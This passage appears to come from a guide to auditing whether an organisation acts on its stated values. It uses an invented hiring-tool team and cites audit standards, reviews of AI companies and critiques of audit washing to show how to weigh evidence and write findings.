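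The result also depends on which rival explanation the auditor considers. The team may change its releases only because a customer's contract requires it. Such a team would also have the test, the logs and truthful interviews, so the evidence might favour genuine concern over the contract by only 2 to 1. If the auditor starts with all three explanations equally likely, the final probabilities are 65% for genuine concern, 32% for the contract and 3% for empty talk. The auditor can be fairly sure that fairness changed some releases, but much less sure that it would still do so after the contract ended.

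It therefore helps to test the weaker claim first. Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating* describes evaluators who tested separately whether an organisation's role was "influential" and whether it was "critical". Dividing the evidence between the two claims risked leaving both unsupported, even though a critical role is also an influential one. An auditor of the invented team should first ask whether fairness ever changes a release, then whether it usually takes priority.

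### Writing the finding

The calculation belongs in the auditor's notes or an appendix, because a bare "95%" in a finding looks like a measurement. Readers need a conclusion in words and enough detail to judge it. After a full audit of the invented team, the finding might read:

> We examined whether fairness to applicants changed the team's releases between 1 January and 31 December. We got the list of 40 releases from customers and matched it to the review records. We closely read all nine records for versions that first showed a large gap between groups, and six others chosen at random. We interviewed all 12 members of the team separately. The company refused to show us the head of product's messages to customers, citing confidentiality. Engineers closed the gap in eight of the nine versions before release. The reviewers approved the ninth with the gap still there and recorded no reason.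 We conclude that the team usually acted when its test found a gap. We did not assess whether the test uses the right measure of fairness. We would change this conclusion if the messages showed that customers had demanded the eight repairs, or if we learned that someone wrote the repair logs after the releases. The head of product disagrees about the ninth version and believes its gap was due to chance.

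Most of these elements come from public auditing. *Report Content*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the standards for audits of US government programmes, tells auditors to state the period covered, the kinds of evidence used, how the items they tested relate to the whole population, and any refusal or long delay in giving them access to records or people. They must also include the views of the responsible officials and identify any issue outside the audit that readers might assume it covered. "Eight of nine" follows GAO's rule that auditors relate the number of cases found to the number examined. GAO also warns against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism, so "recorded no reason" is better than "carelessly recorded no reason".

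The sentence about what would change the conclusion is worth adding even where no standard requires it. It commits the auditor in advance to reconsidering the conclusion if that evidence appears, and a former employee who has seen the messages will know from reading it that they matter.

The opening lines of a finding can show readers how the review was done, as recent reviews of AI companies illustrate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on the company's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers can see that the reviewers published what they thought but checked the company's account against little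 else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by reporting that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that they are largely trusting METR's judgement. An auditor of the invented team could publish a similar list, along with the level of assurance the access allowed.

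### Not applied, not shown, could not be checked

A finding that a company "failed" to demonstrate a value could mean three different things, so an auditor should use a separate term for each.

| Claim about the invented team | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside recruiters score 50 rejected applications every three months | Not applied | The rule was in the handbook all year, and nobody did the work |
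| The team dropped a plan to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment history because it was unfair | Not shown | Three people remember this, but no record supports them |
| The head of product never promises customers a release date before the review | Could not be checked | The company withheld the messages |

A finding of "not applied" requires evidence that contradicts the claim. A finding of "not shown" means the auditor looked in the right places and found too little, so the claim may still be true. A review by METR (2026) illustrates this. In February, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that emerged later, but found the company's own evidence inadequate to establish it. One problem was a staff survey with a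 small sample and coarse questions.

Anthropic also counted one missing response as a "no" when it summarised that survey. An auditor makes the same mistake by writing "not applied" when nobody would hand over the record. Treating an unanswered question as a pass is a similar mistake, but it errs in the company's favour.

"Could not be checked" should not become a safe result for the company, which could otherwise withhold any awkward file by calling it confidential. The auditor should therefore publish who refused, what they refused to provide and the reason they gave. A refusal can also be evidence, but it is often weak because cautious lawyers advise both honest and dishonest companies to refuse. Similarly, if a chat system deleted messages after 30 days under a rule that predates the audit, their absence barely changes the odds that the company applies its values.

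### When checking replaces the practice

The most serious objection to this work is that the checking may replace the practice it checks. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Such rituals can reassure the people who asked for them while the work being checked stays the same or gets worse.

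Suppose an engineer on the invented team used to spend ten hours a week finding out why the tool rejected certain applicants. Once the audits begin, seven of those hours go into results files and decision notes. The next auditor is more impressed because the records have improved, but the engineer now has only three hours a week to investigate rejections.

Later writers use "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to a system that doesn't deserve it. This can happen without fraud. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software used on DNA evidence, argues that a badly designed standard can contribute to audit washing, because an audit can comply with the wording and still fail to achieve what the standard's creators wanted. The study also cites research on New York's hiring law, which found that an audit could meet the legal requirements while assessing bias incompletely.

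The dispute over Delve, the compliance software company, concerns audit reports as well as minutes. Sherry reports that Deepdelver accuses Delve of generating identical reports for all its clients, and that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. If careful and careless clients all get the same favourable report, its likelihood ratio is 1. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be liable.

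ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* takes the objection furthest, calling current fairness audits "legitimation theater" and noting that harm persists despite them. The persistence of harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because harm might have been worse without the audits. The paper's proposal to involve the people affected is more persuasive. If rejected applicants had helped choose the invented team's measure, they would probably have asked about qualified women, whom the existing test left out.

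Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), supports a milder view, concluding that auditing does not inherently undermine values and may strengthen them. In the invented team, a reviewer who has to write down a reason for releasing a version with a gap might notice that there isn't a good one.

Audits also have more effect when somebody can act on them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a review by Birhane and colleagues, which found that audits outside universities often led to sanctions or changes. In one case, the British data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data. The review also warns that powerful organisations can use audits to look accountable when they are not. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Tréhu find that audits could hold AI systems to account, but that present arrangements are not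 yet good enough. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, criticise internal audits more strongly. They think these easily become "safety-washing", and say that external audits need credible standards.

So the objection is right about a good deal of current auditing, but it doesn't justify giving up. Without any checking, a buyer has only the published policy, with its ratio of 1.1. The better response is to watch for signs that the ritual is taking over. In the invented team, these would include:

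- The hours that engineers spend preparing evidence go up while the hours they spend investigating rejections go down.
- People end arguments about applicants by saying "we passed the audit".
- The auditor's report would still make sense with another company's name on it.
- Complaints and planted faults keep revealing problems that the audits missed.
- No release, deadline or budget has changed because of a finding.

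One of these may have an innocent explanation, such as the extra preparation that a first audit always takes. An auditor can reduce the burden by using records the team already keeps for its own work and dropping any form that nobody has read since the last visit. If two audits in a row change nothing except the paperwork, the company should spend the next audit fee on the quarterly check of rejected applications, which nobody has ever done.
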